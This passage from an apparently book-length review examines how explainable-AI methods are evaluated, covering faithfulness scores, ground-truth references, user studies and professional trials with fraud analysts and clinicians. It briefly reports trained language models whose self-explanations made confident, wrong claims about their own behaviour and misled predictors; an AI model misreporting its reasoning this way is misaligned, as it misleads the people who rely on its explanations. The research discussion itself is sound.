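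None of the ten scores tested came close to 1 on ImageNet photographs. Pixel flipping, a deletion score, did best with 0.70, and faithfulness correlation did worst with 0.48. Part of the shortfall comes from the framework, because one of its four measurements is an average *p*-value. That average would be about 0.5 even if small changes had no systematic effect on a score, so most scores can't get much above 0.87.

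The result still counts against faithfulness correlation. This score measures how closely the attributions of randomly chosen groups of pixels match the fall in output when those pixels are removed. After small changes, each of three explanation methods kept its rank 34% of the time in one test and 33% in the other, compared with 33% if the methods were shuffled at random.

The pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel lies on the object, failed differently. After large changes, it lowered the explanation's score in only 20% of cases in one test and 3% in the other. Hedström and colleagues think this is because an object that fills most of the picture is easy to hit.

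The requirement that scores fall after a large change is questionable. If we scramble a network's weights and compute a new explanation, that explanation may describe the scrambled network accurately, in which case a valid faithfulness score should stay high. A continuity score may also stay high, because explanations of a bad model can be as steady as those of a good one.

A score can also pass the tests without measuring anything about explanations. Suppose a score ignores the explanation and returns the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. Small changes hardly affect it, large ones lower it, and it gives every explanation method the same rank. If the framework counted these ties as consistent, this fake score would get about 0.87, more than any of the ten real scores. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable score need not be valid.

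Dummy explanations would expose this fake, because it couldn't distinguish them from real ones. Stassin and colleagues included three dummy methods, such as random heatmaps, alongside nine real ones, and used them to show the limitations of the scores' rankings. Any study could easily add this test.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

Some scores compare heatmaps with regions that people have marked, such as tumours in medical images. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether a closer match means a more faithful explanation. They trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another to also produce heatmaps that move with the picture when someone flips or crops it.

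| | Ordinary training | Training for consistent heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heatmap on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal, IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps matched the tumours better, but the faithfulness scores didn't consistently improve. The differences in insertion and deletion scores are too small to show much on their own, since the scores varied about as much between groups of patients. The scores also come from two different networks, and one may simply be less affected by missing pixels.

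Both networks correctly identified over 94% of pituitary tumours, but the heatmap's brightest pixel was on the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had shown that the rest of the scan can reveal the tumour type in this dataset, partly because of how the images were selected. A heatmap that highlights areas outside the tumour could therefore be faithful. Akter and colleagues recommend measuring the property that the training was meant to improve, but acknowledge that they did not measure the heatmaps' consistency.

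Even a correct reference leaves many choices open. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) represents the same object as a region, an outline, a box or a point, and uses several scores to compare heatmaps with each. Most scores have a soft version, which uses all the attributions, and a hard version, which keeps only the highest and treats them as equal. Suppose a heatmap gives 0.6 to one pixel on the object and 0.1 to each of four pixels off it. The soft share on the object is 60%. The hard share is 100% if we keep one pixel and 20% if we keep all five.

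Karagoz and colleagues ranked combinations of explanation method and reference by how well the two matched. They compared the soft and hard rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. τ was 0.67 for simple artificial pictures but −0.17 for lung scans. On the lung scans, switching between the soft and hard versions changed which form of reference matched best for three of the four explanation methods.

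Artificial data can provide a reference based on the model instead of on an expert's opinion. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends a method that uses computer-drawn birds with separate parts, such as a beak and wings. A part's importance is the change in the network's output when the researcher removes that part to show the background behind it. Because the training pictures include birds with missing parts, removing a part this way avoids the main fault of deletion scores without retraining the network.

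They compared explanation methods on silhouettes of the birds, on sequences of numbers that trace the birds' outlines, and on artificial tables. On the silhouettes, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did best on a measure of overlap with the reference, at 0.38, and LIME did worst, at 0.29. But LIME came first on the other two measures. It scored 0.93 on one of them, while the plain gradient scored 0.50, the same as a random map. On the sequences, one method came first on all three measures, so the measures don't always disagree about which method is best.

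The choice of reference favoured the plain gradient on tables, where it scored 0.98 for overlap with the reference and integrated gradients scored only 0.64. For tables, the researchers had defined a feature's importance as the change in output when they lowered it by a hundredth of its range, which for a smooth model is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients did worse because it measured importance relative to a baseline of zeros. In the example with *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, lowering *x*₁ by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.01, and lowering *x*₂ by the same amount reduces it by 0.02, so *x*₂ is twice as important. This result differs from those obtained by replacing features with zeros or averages.

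A known reference therefore still depends on what the researcher means by importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also note that artificial settings may not capture the complexity of real ones, and want such tests to complement evaluations in real applications.

### Error or different properties?

Scores may disagree because they measure different things. For example, the model max(*x*₁, *x*₂) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). If removed features are replaced with zeros, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so a deletion test correctly shows that *x*₁ is unnecessary. Adding either feature to an all-zero input raises the output from 0 to 1, so an insertion test correctly shows that *x*₁ is sufficient.

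The disagreement about LIME on the silhouettes looks similar. LIME first divided each picture into segments that separated the bird from the background, so it did well on a measure that rewards finding the bird. It did badly at dividing the credit among the bird's parts, which affects the overlap. The overlap is more relevant to someone who needs to know which part mattered.

Experiments can partly settle whether scores differ because of error or because they measure different properties. A researcher can repeat each score with new random samples and slightly different settings. If a score varies between runs as much as it differs from the other scores, the cause is noise, as it seems to be for faithfulness correlation. A difference larger than this variation may mean that the scores measure different properties, or that one of them has a systematic fault.

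To distinguish these, the researcher can use small models with known formulas and change one property of the explanation at a time. For example, blurring a heatmap without making it more accurate shouldn't improve its faithfulness score. They can also check whether scores that measure the same criterion in different ways agree. In LATEC, faithfulness scores that add or remove single pixels mostly agreed, but ROAD correlated negatively with them. Two valid measures of one property shouldn't be negatively correlated, so either some of these scores are faulty or "faithfulness" covers several properties that need separate names.

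There is a further question of whether any of the scores predict how much explanations help people, which the next section takes up.

### Optimizing for the score

Once publication depends on a score, developers have a reason to design methods that score well. The most direct way is to search for the ranking of pixels that gives the best deletion score and present it as the explanation. This would be the ideal method if the score measured faithfulness perfectly. With a real network, however, the search could find a few background pixels that look like a dog's nose when blacked out, changing the prediction from "cat" to "dog". The heatmap would then get an excellent deletion score for highlighting the background.

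Milder versions can occur without bad intentions. A developer who tries several amounts of blurring and keeps the one with the best ROAR result benefits from the bias towards blurry maps, perhaps without knowing it. Reporting only the most favourable results, which Elangovan and Ting call benchmark gaming, has a similar effect.

Klein and colleagues avoided tuning the explanation methods to the scores by adjusting the methods' settings by eye before scoring them, but this may favour settings that make heatmaps look plausible. When a score hardly distinguished between methods, they also adjusted that score's settings, which could exaggerate the differences. They finished both adjustments before ranking the methods, so they couldn't use them to pick a winner.

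A better safeguard is to tune a method with one score, then judge it with another that works differently and uses different replacements, much as developers hold back test data. If blurring an explanation improves its ROAR result but makes it worse at predicting the effect of changing an applicant's income, the improvement was probably specific to ROAR.

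## Why test with people, and what simplified tasks show

Researchers can compute all the scores in the last section without anyone reading an explanation. The argument for testing explanations with people has four steps:

1. Explanations exist to serve someone's purpose, such as helping an applicant get the next loan or helping a loan officer catch the model's mistakes.
2. A computed property, such as continuity, matters only if it serves that purpose.
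3. Whether it does is an empirical question, because it depends on how people read and use explanations.
4. Researchers therefore have to test explanations with people.

The third step is hard to dispute. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* that there is little evidence on how the usual properties relate to an explanation's suitability in real situations. The second step is easier to challenge, since one could argue that the bank owes an applicant the true reason whether or not it helps them. But the applicant also has to understand that reason. In the borrowing example, a person can read a correct attribution of +1 as advice to borrow more, even though borrowing more would lower the score.

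Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers in the field. The titles or abstracts of 253 suggested an evaluation with people. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had done one.

That figure is probably much too low. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" wasn't on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%, but the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found among papers introducing new methods is about thirty times the original figure. By either count, most papers include no test with people, and some of the tests are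 weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some studies only asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

### Objections

Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who object that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that are closer to what the network does. A survey that Stefanowski describes supports this. The 148 respondents picked the best heatmaps for photographs of animals and said which body parts they thought mattered for recognising each animal. Their choices correlated with their expectations. For example, people who expected stripes to matter for tigers and zebras tended to prefer one particular method.

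This is a good reason not to rely on asking people which explanation they like, but a much weaker reason not to ask them to predict what the model will do. If the bank blames a low income for a refusal actually caused by the postcode penalty, a loan officer who believes that explanation will wrongly predict that the bank would also refuse someone with the same income from another postcode.

User studies can also confuse the quality of the model with the quality of the explanation. If a model is usually right, people can predict its outputs by working out the correct answers themselves, without using the explanation. Researchers can prevent this by using the same model in every condition and choosing test cases so that the model is wrong in half of them. When the participants are language models, a warning may help. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026)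 tells its predictor model that assuming the other model answers correctly will not work.

Cost and repeatability are practical problems. Nauta and colleagues report complaints that user studies are rarely replicable and that online platforms pay participants poorly. But simplified tasks can be fairly cheap and repeatable. One experiment described below cost about $50 for each explanation method tested in one scenario. In another, the researchers repeated their study with 750 new people and got nearly the same results. Suh and colleagues add that standard datasets also took a long time to collect and contain human biases, but researchers still use them.

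Still, a user study can't cover every way to present an explanation, as Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein note in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*. Computed scores can help to narrow the choice. They also found that papers on new methods mostly don't test how the explanations reach users, while user studies often show explanations that no method generated. Such a study can show that a good explanation would help, but not that any existing method produces one.

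The objection that some explanations have no human reader seems right. A bank might use a program to scan the attributions for a million decisions and flag any that depend on postcode. Stefanowski gives a real example, in which networks tended to misclassify people wearing neckties as not smiling. His team used a variant of LRP to find the neurons most closely related to the unwanted concept, applied methods for making the network unlearn it, and checked whether its predictions became fairer. This tested whether the explanations served their purpose, and it didn't need a user study. The conclusion should therefore be that researchers must test explanations in their intended use, which involves people whenever people are the users.

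### Four designs, and what a plausible explanation can pass

Most simplified tests use one of four designs.

| Design | What the participant does | Can a merely plausible explanation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a new case | Studies some explained cases, then predicts the model's output for others | Yes, if the model mostly behaves as people expect |
| Predicting after a change | Sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version | Only if the alterations don't separate the plausible reason from the real one |
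| Spotting errors | Judges whether the model is right, or corrects its output | Yes, if the model is mostly right |
| Rating | Says how clear or satisfying the explanation is | Yes |

For both kinds of prediction, participants' scores depend heavily on which cases the researcher picks. Under the same postcode penalty, applicants from the penalised postcode need to earn £60,000 instead of £45,000. All the applicants in the test have good payment records. A participant who has learned only that the bank lends to people earning £45,000 or more will be wrong about applicants from that postcode who earn between £45,000 and £60,000. The participant will get 90% right if the test has two such applicants out of 20, and 50% if it has ten.

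Error spotting has a similar weakness. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every output scores 90% without catching any errors. An explanation can therefore raise scores just by making people trust the model more.

An explanation can also give away the answer if participants can see the explanation while predicting. LIME's output, for instance, can include the predicted probability. The edge detector with a white square painted on it, from the section on contrastivity, would get a perfect score in such a test because the square's position reveals the class. To prevent this, researchers can show explanations only while participants are learning, or explain the original case and ask about an altered one.

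### Predicting small models of text and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020) used both prediction designs in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They trained one small neural network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and another to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then ran 39 tests, collecting 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

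In the new-case design, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the altered-case design, participants predicted the output for a changed input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, and half of the alterations changed the output.

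Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the output; prototypes, which are similar known cases; a series of edits that changes the output; and a combination of all four. They grouped the results by type of data and then by design, which gave 20 comparisons. Only two showed a clear gain. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 20) from an average of about 71%. In the altered-case design, prototypes raised it by 9.5 points (roughly 1 to 18) from about 63%.

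Even this may overstate the benefit. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, we would expect about one false positive if none of the explanations helped. The prototype method also replaces the last layer of the network, so participants who saw its explanations were predicting a somewhat different model. But the intervals are wide enough that the experiment could have missed useful effects from several of the other methods.

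The network rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that rating. An altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it didn't help participants predict that the output would become negative. For that, they needed to know which words were necessary for the positive rating.

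Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reason for the output, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

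### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised this before-and-after design because participants may improve simply through practice. They gave each participant only one condition and hid the explanations during the tests. Participants studied five pictures with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with more pictures. The experiment measured usefulness after *K* examples as

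$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{\text{accuracy of people who saw explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who did not}}$$

The team recruited 1,150 people online and kept 723 in the analysis after screening. They tested six attribution methods in three scenarios. As a control, some participants saw maps of each picture's eye-catching regions, computed without using the network. The table gives the average utility over the three rounds.

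| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first scenario, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by backgrounds such as snow. Grad-CAM helped most, raising accuracy in the last round from 63% to 84%. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that most people can't tell apart, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no explanation. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the methods helped.

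Colin and colleagues also computed a deletion score for each method and found that it did not predict usefulness. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores. They call this alarming because such scores drive the development of new methods. But only the first two scenarios are informative here, so the comparison rests on twelve data points. Deletion scores also depend on how the researcher removes pixels, so faithful explanations might still be useful even if deletion scores don't identify them well. The control maps didn't help, which suggests that a heatmap needs some connection to the network to be useful.

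The researchers think the heatmaps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features of those parts mattered. A participant who learns that the ears mattered still doesn't know whether the network was responding to their shape or their size. The leopard and jaguar heatmaps in the section on contrastivity were uninformative for the same reason. The researchers also found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, although the three scenarios also differ in other ways.

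These experiments used older image-recognition networks, and newer models might give different results. The finding that the best method depends on the task may hold for longer. For example, the plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves.

### When an open model hides its mistakes

A display that helps people predict a model may not help them notice its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that multiplied features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, by fixed weights and added the results. Some saw the weights and others saw only the model's output. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions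 nearly always gave the same rounded predictions, so any differences in participants' behaviour came mainly from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. As expected, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow the model more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

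The most surprising result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between participants who saw the weights and those who didn't.

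People in this experiment saw the model itself, so the explanation was completely faithful. It was also perfectly repeatable and continuous, because the weights were the same for every apartment. People still overlooked a mistake. These properties are therefore not enough to ensure that people catch errors, though the result doesn't show that they are harmful. The result also means that researchers can't use a prediction test to tell whether an explanation will help people catch errors.

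### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Language models can explain their own answers, and recent experiments test whether those explanations help others predict the model's behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. In one example, the original question is "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and the follow-up is "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

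The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The clearer result is that people became much more confident without becoming much more accurate, though Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't determine its answer.

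Explanations helped much more when other language models made the predictions, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains may be inflated, because the models could apparently decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than chance, so the explanations may have helped partly by making it guess more often. The model also gave the same predictions as people only about 60% of the time, even though there were just two possible answers. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants in this task.

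Most of the newer experiments nevertheless seem to use language models as the predictors, and their results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help predict the behaviour of leading models. It compares predictions with and without explanations in seven domains, using naturally occurring variations of the questions instead of generated ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes with five predictor models of different strengths. Ordinary self-explanations from two Qwen models did not help the predictors. After training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour.

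The choice of cases may explain part of the conflict. A plausible explanation can be enough to predict a model's behaviour when it is as expected, but predicting unusual behaviour requires the real reason. The predictor's strength also matters when training models to explain themselves, since a developer who tested only with a weak predictor would have counted the training as a success. A better design would use several predictors, including people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after test to compare a model's own reasons with feature attributions put into words.

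### Evidence on consistency, continuity and contrastivity

None of these experiments tested whether getting the same explanation for the same case matters to people. Researchers could test this directly by showing loan officers the results of two LIME runs for the same applicant and measuring whether the differences affect their predictions or their trust.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on continuity and contrastivity. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and card payments. In each review, they decided whether the case was risky, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Trained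 networks estimated all the Shapley values in a single pass, which removed the usual sampling noise, so the study did not test repeatability.

Neither higher continuity nor higher contrastivity was associated with clearer explanations or more confident decisions. The odds of a "clear" rating were 21% below average for the most continuous version and 32% below average for the most contrastive one. No version measurably improved the accuracy of decisions, although some made participants more confident.

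The scores limit what we can conclude from this. The study used the same formula for both properties:

$$\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{|f(x)-f(x')|+\delta}$$

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. To measure continuity, *x′* is a slightly altered case and a low value is good. To measure contrastivity, *x′* is a case on the other side of the decision boundary and a high value is good. A version whose attributions change a lot will therefore tend to score well on contrastivity and badly on continuity. The most contrastive version was in fact the least continuous.

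Participants also reviewed one case at a time, so they had little chance to notice whether similar cases got similar explanations. The most contrastive version compares each case with others whose outputs fall in a chosen range, such as accepted applicants. But the display was the same for every version, so participants apparently didn't know which group each case was compared with. This might explain why they found that version confusing, and naming the group might have helped.

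The heatmap experiment by Colin and colleagues hints at how continuity relates to utility. SmoothGrad is more continuous than the plain gradient, and its utility was higher on huskies and wolves (1.20 against 1.06), the same on leaves, and lower on foxes, where neither method helped. Smoothing also removes speckle from the heatmap, so the advantage on huskies and wolves may have come from a cleaner picture rather than continuity.

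Hase and Bansal's prediction test comes closest to testing contrastivity, because they showed participants a series of edits showing what would have changed the output. Seeing the edits raised their accuracy on altered cases by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost 12, so the true effect could be a substantial gain or loss.

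## Tests in the real task

An application-grounded test measures how well people such as fraud analysts and doctors do their work with and without explanations. They have to decide cases in limited time and choose how much attention to give the model, which is a different task from predicting its output.

### What the comparison has to isolate

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for such a test. It must use the real task with a measure of success that the organisation cares about, real data from the place where the model runs, and users who do the job for a living. Its design and analysis must also separate the effect of the explanation from everything else. Our bank would need its own loan officers, recent applications, and a measure such as the money it loses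 through bad loans and wrongly refused customers.

To measure what an explanation adds, a study must compare people who see the model's output alone with people who also see the explanation. Suppose loan officers decide correctly on 70% of applications by themselves, on 80% when they see the model's score, and on 80% when they see the score with an explanation. The explanation has added nothing, but a study that compared only the first and last groups would report a gain of ten points, and many readers would credit the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues for lacking this comparison. Five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from recordings of past operations, and they did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. That is good evidence for the whole system, but the explanations may have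 contributed nothing.

A placebo explanation, made of randomly chosen features, makes the test stricter. If people do equally well with the placebo, the content of the real explanation didn't help them.

### The same three analysts, tested twice

Two experiments with the same online retailer show how much the design matters. The retailer's model, built from many decision trees, gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The software approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the rest. So the explanations have to help with the orders for which the model's predictions are least certain.

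Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three of the retailer's professional analysts to accept or decline orders, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts first judged 200 orders from the transaction data alone, then 200 more with the model's score. In the last stage they also saw explanations, and judged 300 orders for each of three methods: LIME, a version of SHAP for tree models, and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and green if they lowered it.

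Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new orders, but made it more like the analysts' normal work. They kept the real share of fraud, 15%, and let analysts refer a suspicious order to a senior colleague. They used 500 orders in each condition and added two placebos, one with random features and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds on the order's timestamp.

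They also measured lost money instead of accuracy. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Declining a legitimate $100 order costs $80, because half of these customers give up on the purchase and one in ten never comes back, each a loss of $300 in future business. Their measure, "dollar regret", is the total loss as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

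| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Dollar regret, 2024 | Time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| … with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| … with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
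| … with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| … with irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the money lost. The explanations improved none of the outcomes. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds an order and TreeInterpreter by about 14, and the real explanations led to no better decisions than the placebos.

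Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion. The conclusion did change drastically for the score, whose effect on accuracy reversed, but less so for the explanations. They write that explanations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount in the first experiment, but Jesus and colleagues themselves report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The first experiment was designed to detect differences of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

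The unrealistic share of fraud explains part of the contrast. If only 15% of the orders in the first experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had made the same kinds of error at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with the explanations. The data alone would have dropped from first place to fourth. If the errors were also weighted by the costs from the second experiment, and all orders had the same value, the data alone, SHAP and LIME would have been practically tied, with a regret of about 12%.

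Accuracy is a poor measure here. An analyst who approved every order in the second experiment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. On the same assumption about order values, approving every order would have cost the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue. Of the seven conditions, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although the differences between the explanation methods were not significant.

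The time measure also depends on the researchers' choice to count each referral to a senior colleague as ten minutes. Analysts referred 5.9% of orders with the data alone and 2.2% with the score, and this difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved.

The sequence of the conditions may also have affected the results. The analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations and the two placebos last. They may have been slower with SHAP because explanations were still new to them, and by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations. A better design would mix the conditions, although analysts who have already seen explanations might then judge the other orders differently.

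### Ratings and simplified tasks as substitutes

The fraud analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. With the placebos, that extra confidence disappeared, and they rated the quality of their information much lower. So they could tell real explanations from useless ones, but their decisions were no better.

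In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether ratings and simplified tasks can predict the result of a more realistic task. Participants recruited online saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

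In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar meals. In the realistic task, another 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 63% of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the lists of ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. The simplified task had not shown this difference, and a designer who followed the preferences from the realistic task would have chosen the explanation that helped people less when the AI was wrong.

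Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort, because people must study the AI's explanation to predict the AI but can skip it when judging a meal. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people did the realistic task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. Asking professionals to talk through their decisions in a study may therefore change how they use the explanations.

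People in the experiment were also right more often with explanations (74% of the time) than with the AI's answer alone (68%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 19 people were in the group without explanations, and the statistical test seems to have treated every answer as independent. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have by itself. The participants weren't professionals and the explanations didn't come from a real model, so the experiment is more informative about methods of evaluation than about any explanation method.

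### Better decisions or more agreement

In real tasks, as in simplified error-spotting tests, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people trust the model more. A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the model is right in a share *q* of cases, and a doctor who chooses between two options accepts a share *a* of its correct answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. The doctor's accuracy is

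$$qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

If an explanation raises both *a* and *b* by *t*, accuracy changes by (2*q* − 1)*t*. When the model is right 80% of the time, accepting ten percentage points more of both its correct and its wrong advice raises accuracy by six points without making the doctor any better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers should therefore report *a* and *b* separately. In the experiment with meals, people accepted slightly more correct answers with ingredients than with similar meals (*a* was 81% versus 78%) and many more wrong ones (*b* was 52% versus 37%).

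*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which eight professional sleep scorers looked for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in recordings of patients' brain activity and other signals. They worked unaided, with a model that only marked likely arousals, or with a "transparent" version of the same model. When they used a model, they had its help either from the start or only when reviewing their finished work.

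When the scorers used the model for review, the transparent version improved their median score for finding the right events by about 30% over the version without explanations, but it also took them longer. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. This experiment has the strongest result in favour of explanations among those covered here, and it includes the comparison that Lundberg and colleagues left out.

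However, the attributions may not have improved the scoring, for two reasons. First, the transparent version showed DeepLIFT attributions, but it also showed the model's confidence at each moment, its decision threshold and the most likely start of each arousal. The scorers had to mark where arousals start, so the last of these could have helped them even if nobody looked at the attributions. Second, the main analysis compared the scorers with the same clinical standard that the researchers had used to train the model, so scorers who accepted more of the model's suggestions would have moved closer to that standard. Kraft and colleagues warn that closeness to the model may reflect trust or compliance instead of improvement. They used a consensus of human scorers, a more independent reference, only as a secondary check.

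Other recent medical evidence is weaker or less favourable. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that eight kidney specialists and trainees were ten percentage points more accurate with an explained model than without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.62). The study did not test the doctors with the model's output alone. The model was also wrong on only two of the ten test cases, so the doctors had few errors to catch.

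*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a deliberately biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that physicians agreed more with the diagnoses they were shown when a language model explained them, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a study of skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, who found that explanations made lay people more likely to follow a model's mistakes, while experienced physicians resisted bad advice better.

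On this evidence, explanations often change how much weight professionals give to a model. There is much less evidence that they help professionals recognise when the model is wrong. The difference between lay people and experienced physicians is also a good reason not to substitute online volunteers for doctors.

### Finding a flaw that someone planted

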